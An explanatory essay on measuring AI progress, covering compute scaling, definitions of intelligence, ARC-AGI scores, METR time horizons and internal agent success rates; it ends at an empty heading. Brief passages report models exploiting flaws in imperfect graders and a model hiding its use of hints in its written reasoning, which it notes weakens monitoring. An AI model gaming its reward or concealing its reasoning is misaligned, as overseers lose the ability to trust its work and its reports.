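Effective compute measures what goes into AI, and ability need not grow at the same rate. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein and colleagues consider two possibilities. One is that each equal gain in ability takes a tenfold increase in effective compute. The other is that ability grows in proportion to effective compute. If effective compute $E$ grows tenfold a year, then after $t$ years

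$$A = a\log_{10}E \;\Rightarrow\; A = A_0 + at, \qquad A = kE^{b} \;\Rightarrow\; A = A_0 \cdot 10^{bt}$$

If ability grows with the logarithm of computing power, exponential growth in computing power brings only steady progress, as with the chess ratings that Felten used to argue against an intelligence explosion. If ability is instead proportional to computing power raised to the power $b$, it also grows exponentially. When computing power grows tenfold a year, ability grows tenfold a year at $b = 1$ and still doubles every year at $b = 0.3$.

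Genewein and colleagues say that nobody can settle which assumption is right, and that the truth may lie anywhere in between. They lean toward the faster end for recent years, because scores on many benchmarks have sped up and then approached their maximum. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because a score that runs from 0% to 100% usually rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, even if the ability it measures grows at a constant rate.

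Growth could matter a great deal even on the logarithmic assumption. By one estimate, even if spending on hardware stopped growing, better chips and algorithms would still cut the cost of a given AI task at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. The examples given with the estimate include the computing behind an AI-generated proof about the equations of fluid flow.

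More computing power can run a model faster or run more copies of it. This doesn't give the model abilities it lacks, but a thousand copies of a capable programmer can write a lot of software. The main limit is that newer models may need far more computing than older ones, so the same hardware would run fewer copies. People in competition, such as those defending computers against attack, may need the newest models just to keep up.

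### Problems without an answer key

Allen was wrong that smarter software has to wait for a science of cognition. Researchers still don't have one and can't fully explain how their own models work. Yet models now prove new theorems, and Genewein and colleagues cite the rewriting of a 500,000-line program in a different programming language in under two weeks. Allen's other claim, that faster hardware alone is not enough, has held up well, since about half of the growth in effective compute came from software.

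The objection is strongest today for work that no program can check. A computer can verify a formal proof or run tests on a rewritten program, but it can't check whether a research question is worth asking or a policy is wise. For work like this, developers have to use people's judgments as the reward, or train another model to imitate those judgments, and both people and models make mistakes.

Models trained with an imperfect automatic grader tend to learn to exploit its mistakes. In 2022 Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to score well with such a grader, and used a second model as a stand-in for true quality. The grader's scores kept rising, but the second model's scores rose at first and then fell. The decline came later with larger graders trained on more examples, so extra computing power can also help improve the grader. Still, more practice with an imperfect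 grader can make a model worse, which is much less of a danger when a program can check the whole answer.

Models also improve at tasks without checkable answers, but by other means. Better prediction of text helps with every kind of writing, and a model that has learned to look for errors in its algebra may also look for them in an essay. How much of this skill carries over is uncertain. Some questions, such as those tested in drug trials, take years to answer, and faster computers don't shorten that time.

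In 2020 Carlsmith gave three examples of tasks that a brain can perform: solving a complex software problem within an hour, answering the Putnam mathematics competition perfectly within six hours, and reviewing a paper for the journal *Nature* within a week as well as an average reviewer. AI systems now write complex software and solve Putnam problems, and they could practice both with a program that checked their answers. They also write fluent reviews, but it may not be clear whether a reviewer was right about a paper until other scientists have tried to build on it.

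## Can human and machine reasoning be measured on one scale?

Nobody has found a single scale for human and machine reasoning, and there may not be one. Even without one, machines would surpass people if they came to lead at practically every task, because they would be ahead however anyone added up the results. Claims about how fast machines are improving are harder to support without a shared scale, because the same results can look like steady progress or explosive growth depending on the measure used.

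Anyone who compares people with machines has to decide what to measure, how much weight to give each ability, and how to score the results. They also need reason to think that a high score reflects reasoning and not, say, a good memory.

### What to measure

In 2007 the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment is anything that responds to actions with observations and rewards, such as a maze or a board game. They score an agent $\pi$, which can be a person or a program, by

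$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

where $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the reward the agent can expect in environment $\mu$, and $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates that environment. Simple environments therefore count for more. One that takes ten more bits to describe has about a thousandth of the weight.

Nobody can calculate this score exactly, because no general method finds the shortest program. The score also depends on the programming language used. In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter showed that the right choice of language can put almost any program near the top, and they called the measure "entirely subjective".

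The AI researcher François Chollet defined intelligence in 2019 as efficiency at learning new skills. He argued against measuring it by success at tasks, because developers can make a system succeed at any one task with enough data. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, summarizes Chollet's definition as capability per unit of input, where the inputs can include training data, built-in knowledge and computing power.

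Current models do very well by Legg and Hutter's definition, which ignores how an agent acquired its abilities. Chollet's definition measures how efficiently an agent learns new skills, so the result depends on which inputs count. A thirteen-year-old has heard or read roughly 100 million words at most, while the model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained in 2022 learned from 1.4 trillion words and word pieces, about 14,000 times as many. If this training data counts, models learn very slowly. Once trained, though, they can pick up some new skills quickly. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI's model used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels in a set of unfamiliar video games. People also have a head start because evolution has shaped their brains, and nobody knows how many words of training that is worth.

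A single measure, how well a language model predicts the next word, covers every kind of text. thezvi reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI has published a version of this score for its models over time and suggested using it to track progress. People can take the same test. In 2022, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues asked volunteers to guess the next word of web pages and found that they did worse than a small language model from 2020. Machines therefore overtook people on this scale while machines still got long multiplication wrong. The scale may be good for comparing models, but few people would accept it as a measure of human reasoning.

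### One ladder or many?

Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, professors at the University of Sydney, think the comparison makes no sense. The Week quotes them as writing that there is "no single ladder that humans and machines are climbing". They argue that AI is far ahead of people at some tasks and hopeless at others that any child can do, and that people imagine a race between the two only because the systems talk as we do.

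Any overall score depends on somebody's choice of weights. The Conversation's *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (2026) reports that mathematics makes up 41% of Humanity's Last Exam, a well-known test of expert-level questions. If a model went from 40% to 90% in mathematics and improved at nothing else, its total would rise by more than 20 points.

But a machine that does better than people at every task comes out ahead whatever weight each task gets. Good's ultraintelligent machine avoids the problem of choosing weights because, by definition, it does better than people at everything.

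A machine can be ahead of people overall even if it does worse on a few tasks. Suppose it beats people by 20 points on most tasks and loses by 60 points on the rest. It has the higher overall score unless the tasks it loses carry at least a quarter of the total weight. Someone who thinks people are still ahead would have to explain why those few tasks deserve that much weight.

An average score is sometimes misleading because it lets strengths make up for weaknesses, and many jobs don't. Suppose a job has ten steps that must all succeed. A machine that always gets nine of them right but manages the last only 10% of the time averages 91%, and a person who gets each step right 90% of the time averages 90%. Yet the machine finishes only 10% of its jobs, while the person finishes about 35%. Research projects are often like this. A machine could therefore surpass people on any sensible average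 and still need people for a step it does badly, which would limit how much it could speed up research on its own.

### What numbers to assign

People who agree on which of two systems is better may still disagree about how much better it is. Ord considers this problem much less widely recognized than the lack of an agreed definition of intelligence, and his example is chess. In the statistical model behind chess ratings, each player has a strength $s$, and the odds that player A beats player B are the ratio of their strengths:

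$$\frac{P(A\ \text{wins})}{P(B\ \text{wins})} = \frac{s_A}{s_B}, \qquad \text{Elo rating} = 400\log_{10}s + \text{constant}$$

A chess rating is the logarithm of a player's strength. The straight line in ratings that Felten used to argue against an intelligence explosion therefore also represents exponential growth in strength. Ord finds it unclear which description is better, so chess can't settle whether AI progress is linear or exponential.

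Reliability has the same ambiguity. If a system's success rate rises from 90% to 99% to 99.9%, it gains nine percentage points and then less than one, which looks like a slowdown. But the average number of tasks per mistake rises from 10 to 100 to 1,000, which looks like exponential growth. If the system reached 100%, that number would become infinite, and a chart of it would show a singularity even though the system had only stopped making mistakes at one kind of task. Ord borrows the physics term "coordinate singularity" for an infinity that comes from the choice of measure, and notes that the time horizon, a popular measure of AI ability, could become infinite in much the same way.

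The choice of scoring scale can change the date when machines overtake people if we combine several tests, but not if we use only one. Suppose a machine scores 90 on one test and 35 on another, and a person scores 60 on both. The machine is ahead on the ordinary average, by 62.5 to 60. If we instead average the logarithms of the scores and convert back, the person is ahead, by 60 to 56. A machine is ahead under every choice of weights and scales only if it leads on every test.

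### The Riemann hypothesis and the coffee mugs

Machines don't lead on every test yet, and two results from November 2026 show how uneven their abilities are. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude, the company's AI, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day. Alpöge said he guided the approach until Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

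Four days after the proof came out, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) introduced a test of 544 questions that, unlike those in Humanity's Last Exam, most people find easy. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

The researchers started from questions that at least one of five leading models had got wrong at least once in four tries. They kept only questions that were simple, needed no expertise and made a model's failure look absurd. They then built a family of four closely related questions around each one. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The same five averaged 86% when a model had to be right on repeated tries and on every variant in a family. Each of the five answered every question correctly at least once when given four tries, so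 they had the ability but did not use it consistently.

Some of this drop comes from errors compounding. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets four answers in a row right only 89% of the time, as would a person with the same error rate. Because Kelly and colleagues chose questions to produce failures, the exam doesn't measure how often models fail at easy tasks in general, but it does show that the best models now fail fairly rarely even on these questions.

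Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less there than with text. But people aren't always better at judging what is in a scene. *FlowBench* (2026) compares people with models on spatial questions, some of which involve objects that have moved. When asked which things were closer to each other, people were right 87% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 94%. When asked which were within a certain distance, the figures were 71% and 86%. The comparison is rough because people and models answered different selections of questions. People made mistakes mainly because they didn't update their mental picture of the scene after something had moved.

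### Do people and machines find the same problems hard?

If human and machine reasoning could be measured on one scale, problems that are harder for people would also be harder for machines. Holmes and Schmitt (2026), in *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, tested this on 50 problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that people usually solve by writing a program. They measured human difficulty by the times of the five fastest solvers, and machine difficulty by how much text a model generated for each correct answer, including its failed attempts.

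The mathematician Timothy Gowers had suggested that people search for proofs more selectively than machines do. A machine might then be much faster on easy problems but fall behind as they get harder. Holmes and Schmitt turned this into a formula:

$$t_{\text{machine}} = a \cdot t_{\text{human}}^{\,b}$$

If Gowers was right, $b$ should be greater than 1. It was less than 1 for 20 of the 25 AI systems with usable data. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4, one of the strongest, it was 0.64, so the model produced only about 4.4 times as much text for a problem that took people ten times as long.

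On logarithmic scales, human solving time explained about half of the variation in GPT-5.4's effort. So within this one kind of mathematics, many of the same problems are hard for both people and machines. Riemer and Peter's objection is much stronger when we compare mathematics with counting coffee mugs.

The result doesn't show that machines reason better than people on hard problems. The formula was fitted only to problems that a model solved in at least half of its attempts, so it leaves out the ones the model nearly always failed. GPT-5.4's success rate fell by roughly half with every four hours of human solving time. Machines also write code very quickly, which may hide slower progress on the mathematics, and they may waste effort checking easy answers, which would make $b$ look smaller.

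In June 2026 Holmes and Schmitt asked why models that did so well on these puzzles had not visibly sped up research mathematics. One of their guesses was that research often requires inventing new concepts, while the puzzles mostly reward knowing existing techniques. The Riemann proof, which came five months later, makes it much harder to argue that the puzzles were close to the limit of what models could do, though the model had guidance from Alpöge.

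### Is written reasoning real reasoning?

Recent models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and people disagree about whether this is reasoning or an imitation of it. In June 2025 Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple made the best-known case for doubt, in *The Illusion of Thinking*. They used puzzles that they could make gradually harder. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With $n$ disks, the shortest solution takes $2^n - 1$ moves.

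On easy puzzles, models that wrote out their reasoning did no better than ordinary ones. On harder puzzles the reasoning models did better, but once the puzzles passed a certain size, both kinds failed completely. Close to that point, the reasoning models began to write less, although they had room to write more. Giving them the method for solving the puzzle barely helped, which suggests they could not reliably follow it.

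Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. The Apple team had required models to write out every move. Solving the puzzle with fifteen disks takes 32,767 moves, more than the models had room to write. The team also counted it as a failure when models didn't solve certain river-crossing puzzles that had no solution. When Lawsen asked instead for a short program to solve the fifteen-disk puzzle, several models wrote one.

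Occasional wrong moves explain some of the remaining failures. A model that gets 99.9% of its moves right completes the 1,023 moves needed for ten disks only 36% of the time. But they don't explain all of them, since later in 2025 Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues let models solve the tower in stages, and the models still failed at about eight disks. The models easily handled solvable river crossings, though, even with more than a hundred pairs of travelers.

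*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies a distinction that the linguist Noam Chomsky drew in 1965 between competence (what someone can do) and performance (what they do on a particular occasion). A child may fail a test of whether she understands other people's beliefs because she misunderstands the question. Few people could write out the 1,023 moves that solve a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle without a slip, but that wouldn't show that they can't reason. Success can also mislead, because the puzzle's solution is in many programming textbooks and a model that solves it may only be repeating what it memorized.

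A model's written steps also may not show how it reached its answer. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to questions and examined the cases where a model changed its answer to match the hint. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only about 25% of the time. The written steps are therefore an incomplete record, even though writing them helps models get more answers right. This is a serious problem for anyone monitoring a model by reading its reasoning. It matters less for whether machines will overtake people, because a proof that Lean has checked is correct however the prover found it.

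### Contamination and saturation

Contamination happens when a test's questions or answers get into a model's training data, so that the model can score well from memory. Test designers try to prevent it by keeping questions private. Kelly and colleagues, for example, have released only about a fifth of theirs. Contamination is even less likely to explain a proof of a famous open problem, since there was no earlier proof to copy.

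Developers can also train a model on a test's format without using its questions. In July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on the game-based test ARC-AGI-3, nearly four times the previous record. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic had developed the model after the format became public. On a private test of similar games, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, and it did worse when a game combined rules in an unfamiliar way. We would expect these results if Anthropic had trained the model on games like those in ARC-AGI-3, but they don't prove that it did.

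Saturation is the opposite problem, in which a test becomes so easy that it can't distinguish between models. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, describes this happening to MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers subjects from history to genetics. The best model scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so no model can score much above 93% without cheating. Once scores level off near that limit, the test can't show whether models are still improving.

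Researchers then write a harder test. Humanity's Last Exam was one replacement for MMLU, and its top score rose from 13.4% in early 2025 to 44.7% by April 2026. But Lee points out that there is no obvious way to tell how much harder it is than MMLU, so the two sets of scores can't be combined into one record of progress. The time horizon avoids some of this problem by grading tasks by how long they take people.

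### The ARC-AGI tests

Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests to measure learning instead of memory. In ARC-AGI-2, a system sees a few examples of how one colored grid turns into another and has to work out the rule. The winning score in the yearly competition was 24% in 2025. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score in December 2026 was 91.25% and that four teams passed the 85% needed for the grand prize.

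ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, consists of simple games without instructions, in which the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. People with no preparation solved all 135 of them. The best AI model scored 0.37%, as The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported at the time. The score for each level a system completes is

$$\min\left(1,\ \left(\frac{\text{human actions}}{\text{AI actions}}\right)^2\right)$$

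where the human figure comes from the second-best of ten first-time players. Squaring makes low scores look especially bad, since a system that finishes a level in ten times as many actions as the person gets 1% and not 10%. The cap has the opposite effect at the top. It gives no credit for using fewer actions than the person, so the test can show machines catching up with people but not how far they have gone past them.

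Scores also depend heavily on the software around the model. The standard setup lets a model keep only the notes it chooses to write, or, in the earliest of the tests below, discards its reasoning after every action. Another setup preserves the reasoning between moves. The figures come from ARC Prize, from Faisal and from The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*:

| Model | Standard setup | Reasoning preserved |
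|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The column for the standard setup is fairer for comparing models with each other, because that setup treats every company's model alike. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads there with 81.2%. The other column seems fairer for comparing models with people, because a person playing the game doesn't forget their reasoning after every move. Chollet accepts general-purpose settings that any customer can use, as long as testers report them, but not software built specially for the test.

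On that view, models went from scoring almost nothing to matching the human standard in about six months on a test built around Chollet's own idea of intelligence. Some of the gain may come from practice on similar games, and the test is too narrow to show that models learn everything as efficiently as people do. The ARC Prize Foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas, not just applying known ones.

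## Is measured AI ability still growing exponentially?

Measured AI ability is still growing exponentially on software tasks that a program can grade. In November 2026 the best models could complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and the length of these tasks was doubling roughly every 3.6 months, almost twice as fast as the trend published in early 2025. But in records of real work inside AI companies, models succeed on much shorter tasks, and the records cover too few months to establish a trend. Models still do worse than people on tasks that require judgment.

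### How to measure a time horizon

The best-known record of AI progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR measures how hard a task is by how long a person takes to do it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), a METR paper, justifies this measure by arguing that AI systems often have the skills for each step but struggle to string many steps together.

METR starts by hiring skilled people, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task as fast as they can. The geometric mean of the successful attempts becomes the task's length, so times of one hour and four hours make a two-hour task. METR then gives an AI system the same instructions and runs it on each task several times, usually six or eight. A program marks each run as a success or a failure. Finally, METR fits a curve to the results:

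$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $p$ is the chance of success on a task of length $t$, and $\beta$ is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t = h$, the chance is exactly one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. Setting $p$ to 0.8 gives the 80% time horizon:

$$h_{80} = h \cdot \left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours but an 80% horizon of only a little over an hour, which corresponds to a slope $\beta$ of about 0.6. With that slope, if horizons grow tenfold each year, a task that models now complete half the time will have a success rate of 80% after one year and 94% after two.

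The horizon measures task length by how long people take, though it is often misread as the time an AI can work alone. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI systems are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Success also varies among tasks of the same length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always solved about a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

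### A shorter doubling time

METR has published three main estimates of the trend, and they imply very different things about the coming year:

| Published | Doubling time | Growth in a year | What a 40-hour horizon becomes in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 7 months, since 2019 | 3.3-fold | about 130 hours |
| January 2026 | 131 days, since 2023 | 6.9-fold | about 280 hours |
| November 2026 | about 3.6 months | 10-fold | about 400 hours |

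A work year is about 2,000 hours. Starting from 40 hours, models would reach 2,000 in about 20 months at the fastest of these rates and a little over three years at the slowest.

The choice of tasks accounts for some of the difference. In January 2026 METR enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and retested 14 models. For models released since 2023, the doubling time was 165 days on the old collection and 131 days on the new one. GPT-5's horizon was 55% longer on the new collection, while that of a late-2023 version of GPT-4 was 57% shorter. METR thinks the new collection probably has a slightly different mix of difficulty.

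The latest estimate comes from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a further update that added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the 3.6-month figure and names OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as one of the models that can finish tasks that would take a person about a work week.

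In 2025 METR found that an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. Later data make a single exponential less convincing, because doublings have come faster since 2023. This could be superexponential growth, or one switch from a slower exponential to a faster one. The switch seems a little more likely, because the doubling time has apparently stopped shrinking. In January METR put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, and the November figure is about 110 days, but this is weak evidence because the tasks changed in between. Growth also shows no sign of returning to the old pace. The forum post *METR time horizons now 10x year* sketched one scenario in which doublings would slow to seven months again by the end of 2026, and so far they haven't.

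### Too few hard tasks

A horizon is hard to estimate when a model succeeds at nearly everything. For most of 2026 METR had no tasks longer than 30 hours. It had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and it estimated the lengths of the rest. Lee reports that the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, a range of 3.7 doublings, or more than a year of progress at the recent pace. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached roughly 16 hours in May 2026. METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

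In March 2026 METR examined how much its results depended on its analysis choices. It had just corrected a mistake that had inflated recent horizons by up to a quarter. Other reasonable curves would lower the 50% horizons of recent models by as much as 35%, and could double their 80% horizons. One reason is that the standard curve is sensitive to failures on very easy tasks. When METR changed Opus 4.6's record to show success on every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the record had improved, because the curve could now be steeper.

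The human times are noisy too. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts are within about a factor of three of a task's true length. The longest measured times are therefore likely to be overestimates, which inflates the horizons of the best models. Correcting for this might lower those horizons by about 30%, though METR couldn't rule out anything from 0% to 60%. A few tasks can also change a model's horizon a lot. Without the publicly available tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon drops from 12 hours to about 7, mainly because it did so well on five public machine-learning tasks. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of them.

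These errors affect the level much more than the trend. From GPT-4 in November 2023 to Opus 4.6, the horizon rose from 3.6 minutes to 12 hours, doubling every 3.5 months. If the 12-hour figure should be 30% lower, the doubling time was 3.8 months.

### An S-curve that leveled off at three hours

The strongest statistical challenge to the claim of exponential growth is *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, February 2026). METR had said that an S-curve fitted to its data would have an inflection point far in the future. Ge and colleagues fitted one to the 15 leading models in METR's data and found that the inflection point had already passed, on 6 June 2025.

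They didn't highlight the ceiling, but we can estimate it. METR measured 94 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, and 109 minutes for Grok 4, released that July. The curve therefore passed through about 100 minutes at its inflection point in June, so its ceiling was twice that, a little over three hours.

Eleven days after the paper's date, METR published a horizon for Opus 4.6, which it later corrected to about 12 hours. Comparing that with the curve's ceiling is slightly unfair, because the estimate used the new tasks, on which GPT-5's horizon was 55% longer than on the old ones. Raising the ceiling by 55% brings it to about five hours, the bottom of the confidence interval for Opus 4.6. But a work week is eight times as long as the raised ceiling, so this curve was wrong.

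The fit by Ge and colleagues went wrong partly because they minimized squared errors in minutes. Missing the newest model's 173 minutes by 20% adds about 1,200 to the total, while missing GPT-4's five minutes by a factor of two adds less than 30. The fit therefore depends almost entirely on the last few models, whose time horizons had grown in nearly a straight line. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so equal percentage errors count equally. With either method, early data reveal little about an S-curve's ceiling.

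The second model in the paper is more interesting, because it includes a reason for the growth. It separates the ability of the underlying language model from the gain that comes from training it to reason in steps:

$$h = \gamma_1 \cdot \text{base} \cdot (1 + \gamma_2 \cdot \text{reasoning})$$

The base and reasoning parts each follow their own S-curve. Because the two are multiplied together, fast growth in a new technology can hide a stall in an old one and keep the total looking exponential. Ge and colleagues put the inflection point in November 2024 for the base part and June 2026 for the reasoning part. On this view, progress levels off unless another breakthrough of similar size arrives. Kurzweil also thought that exponential growth came from one S-curve after another, but he expected the next one to arrive in time to keep growth exponential.

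This model's forecast was close to METR's exponential until July 2026. The 173 minutes measured in November 2025 would have grown to about six hours by then if it doubled every seven months. The reasoning part could at most double the total after its inflection point, and the base part had little left to add. So the model's ceiling is probably not much more than 12 hours, which recent AI models have also passed.

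Ge and colleagues said they aimed to show how fragile forecasts of exponential growth are. They called continued exponential growth plausible and did not claim to have shown that AI was leveling off, although their conclusion described progress as "plateauing or possibly linear". Their specific curves failed, but it is still reasonable to think that the trend depends on a series of breakthroughs, and METR's chart does not guarantee another one.

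### Unequal steps

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is a much smaller advance for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. METR's chart makes the two advances look equal because it gives equal space to equal multiples of task length. METR assumes that each doubling of length adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian reanalyzed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and instead let the data determine how difficulty rises with the time people take. They found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Outside that range, METR's assumption holds fairly well.

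When some groups of tasks were hidden, the method predicted their results better than the standard kind of curve on all twelve measures of accuracy. Most of the improvement was for models from the GPT-4 era, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the two methods gave nearly the same results, so recent horizons barely change.

Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. They also estimated each system's ability without converting it into hours. After rescaling, these estimates matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than the pair's own improved horizon estimates did. METR's chart may therefore be a better measure of ability than of task length.

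On that ability scale, progress is a straight line, and the odds of success on any task grow by about the same factor each year. As with chess ratings, whether to call this linear or exponential depends on the scale. Measuring ability in hours makes the chart easy to understand, but may become misleading as tasks get longer. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the steady relationship between human time and difficulty should continue for tasks longer than a day. If week-long and month-long tasks are about equally hard for AI, the horizon could jump from a week to a month after a small improvement. If difficulty instead rises steeply, the horizon could stall while models keep getting better.

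### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index combines many benchmarks into one score instead of measuring ability in hours. It estimates how hard each benchmark is and how able each model is by finding the values that best fit all the results. A model doesn't need to have taken every test, so the index can continue after an old benchmark saturates. The disadvantage is that a point on the index has no everyday meaning.

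The index still offers a useful check on METR's results. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam cites a rule of thumb that about five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. According to a Russian-language news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), Epoch AI found that leading models had gained 14 points a year since late 2024, and OpenAI's internal version of the index shows a gain of 16.4 points a year since August 2025. By the rule of thumb, the time horizon would double every 4.3 months at the first rate and every 3.7 at the second, very close to METR's latest figure.

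The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the rule comes from models that METR had tested. If the horizon and the index both rose steadily over the same period, converting one into the other would give matching rates automatically. Only newer models provide a real test. Both measures also rely heavily on tasks with checkable answers. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, the three measures that showed a speed-up were mostly about programming and mathematics. A fourth, WeirdML V2, which gives models no external tools, showed no speed-up, but it had too little early data to be conclusive.

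Models that companies have not released may be improving faster still. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR measured Anthropic's progress on an index of this kind and found it had been about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Naam notes that much of Anthropic's acceleration in public models came from catching up with its competitors, and people disagree about how much AI itself contributed.

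### From benchmarks to jobs

The oldest complaint about METR's chart is that its tasks are too tidy. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes METR's own list of ways the tasks differ from real work: a program scores every task, no task involves working with or against anyone else, and few penalize mistakes or limit resources. METR agrees that this matters, and has found that AI systems do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when a program tests it.

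In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects to the 50% success standard, arguing that a programmer who failed half the time would not keep the job. He also points out that there is no data for 95% or 99% success. METR replies that measuring a 99% horizon would take many very short tasks, and that the trends at 50% and 80% are similar enough to expect the same trend at higher levels.

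AI companies have now begun to publish figures that can test this expectation. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents, which are models that work through a job on their own, complete research tasks without help:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, so the length of task they could complete at a given success rate more than doubled in seven months.

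The averages combine very different success rates. Agents succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring training runs, 35% of jobs launching them and 25% of jobs writing the code that serves finished models to users. For broader types of work, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

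In November 2026 Naam used these figures and similar ones from Google to argue that the famous charts badly overstate what AI can do. He calculated that agents at OpenAI complete 80% of tasks that take about 16 minutes, while agents at Google complete 80% of tasks that take about 9 minutes. His figure for OpenAI is higher than the company's own because he allowed for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Horizons estimated from the Epoch index were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. He also found that OpenAI's 80% horizon had grown much more slowly between June and October than the charts implied, so the gap was widening.

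OpenAI's table suggests how this can be true while success on long tasks is rising so fast. METR's curve, fitted to the two figures for each month, gives these rough horizons:

| Horizon at OpenAI | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | about 50 minutes | about 2 hours 10 minutes |
| 80% | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

By this estimate, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months while the 80% horizon barely moved. Agents got much better at long tasks but still failed too many short ones to raise the 80% horizon much. The 80% figures are far outside the range of the data, so their closeness to Naam's 16 minutes may be luck. Still, they show why the growth rate in real work may depend heavily on how much reliability the work needs. METR expects every level of reliability to follow the same trend, but this may not hold outside its own tasks.

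METR times contractors who are new to a project, and an expert who knows it well may be up to ten times as fast. A 40-hour task on METR's scale could then take someone inside the company four hours. The size of the gap also depends on reliability. At 50% reliability, METR's work week is about 18 times as long as the OpenAI horizon estimated above, and a tenfold correction would reduce that gap to about twofold. At 80%, the same correction would reduce Naam's 33-fold gap to about threefold.

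Naam acknowledges that even a hundredfold gap is only about seven doublings, which would take about two years at METR's latest pace. That estimate holds only if AI's performance on real work is improving at the same pace, which Naam denies. In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, Hanania uses Naam's article to answer a critic who had inferred from METR's horizons and the Epoch index that AI would soon transform the world.

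Naam has shown that readers should not treat METR's hours as hours of ordinary work. His claim that real-world progress is much slower is less well supported. It depends on a few months of data, mostly from one company, and OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved. The success rates understate progress if researchers now delegate harder jobs of the same estimated length, and overstate it if they have learned which jobs suit the agents.

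### Work that needs judgment
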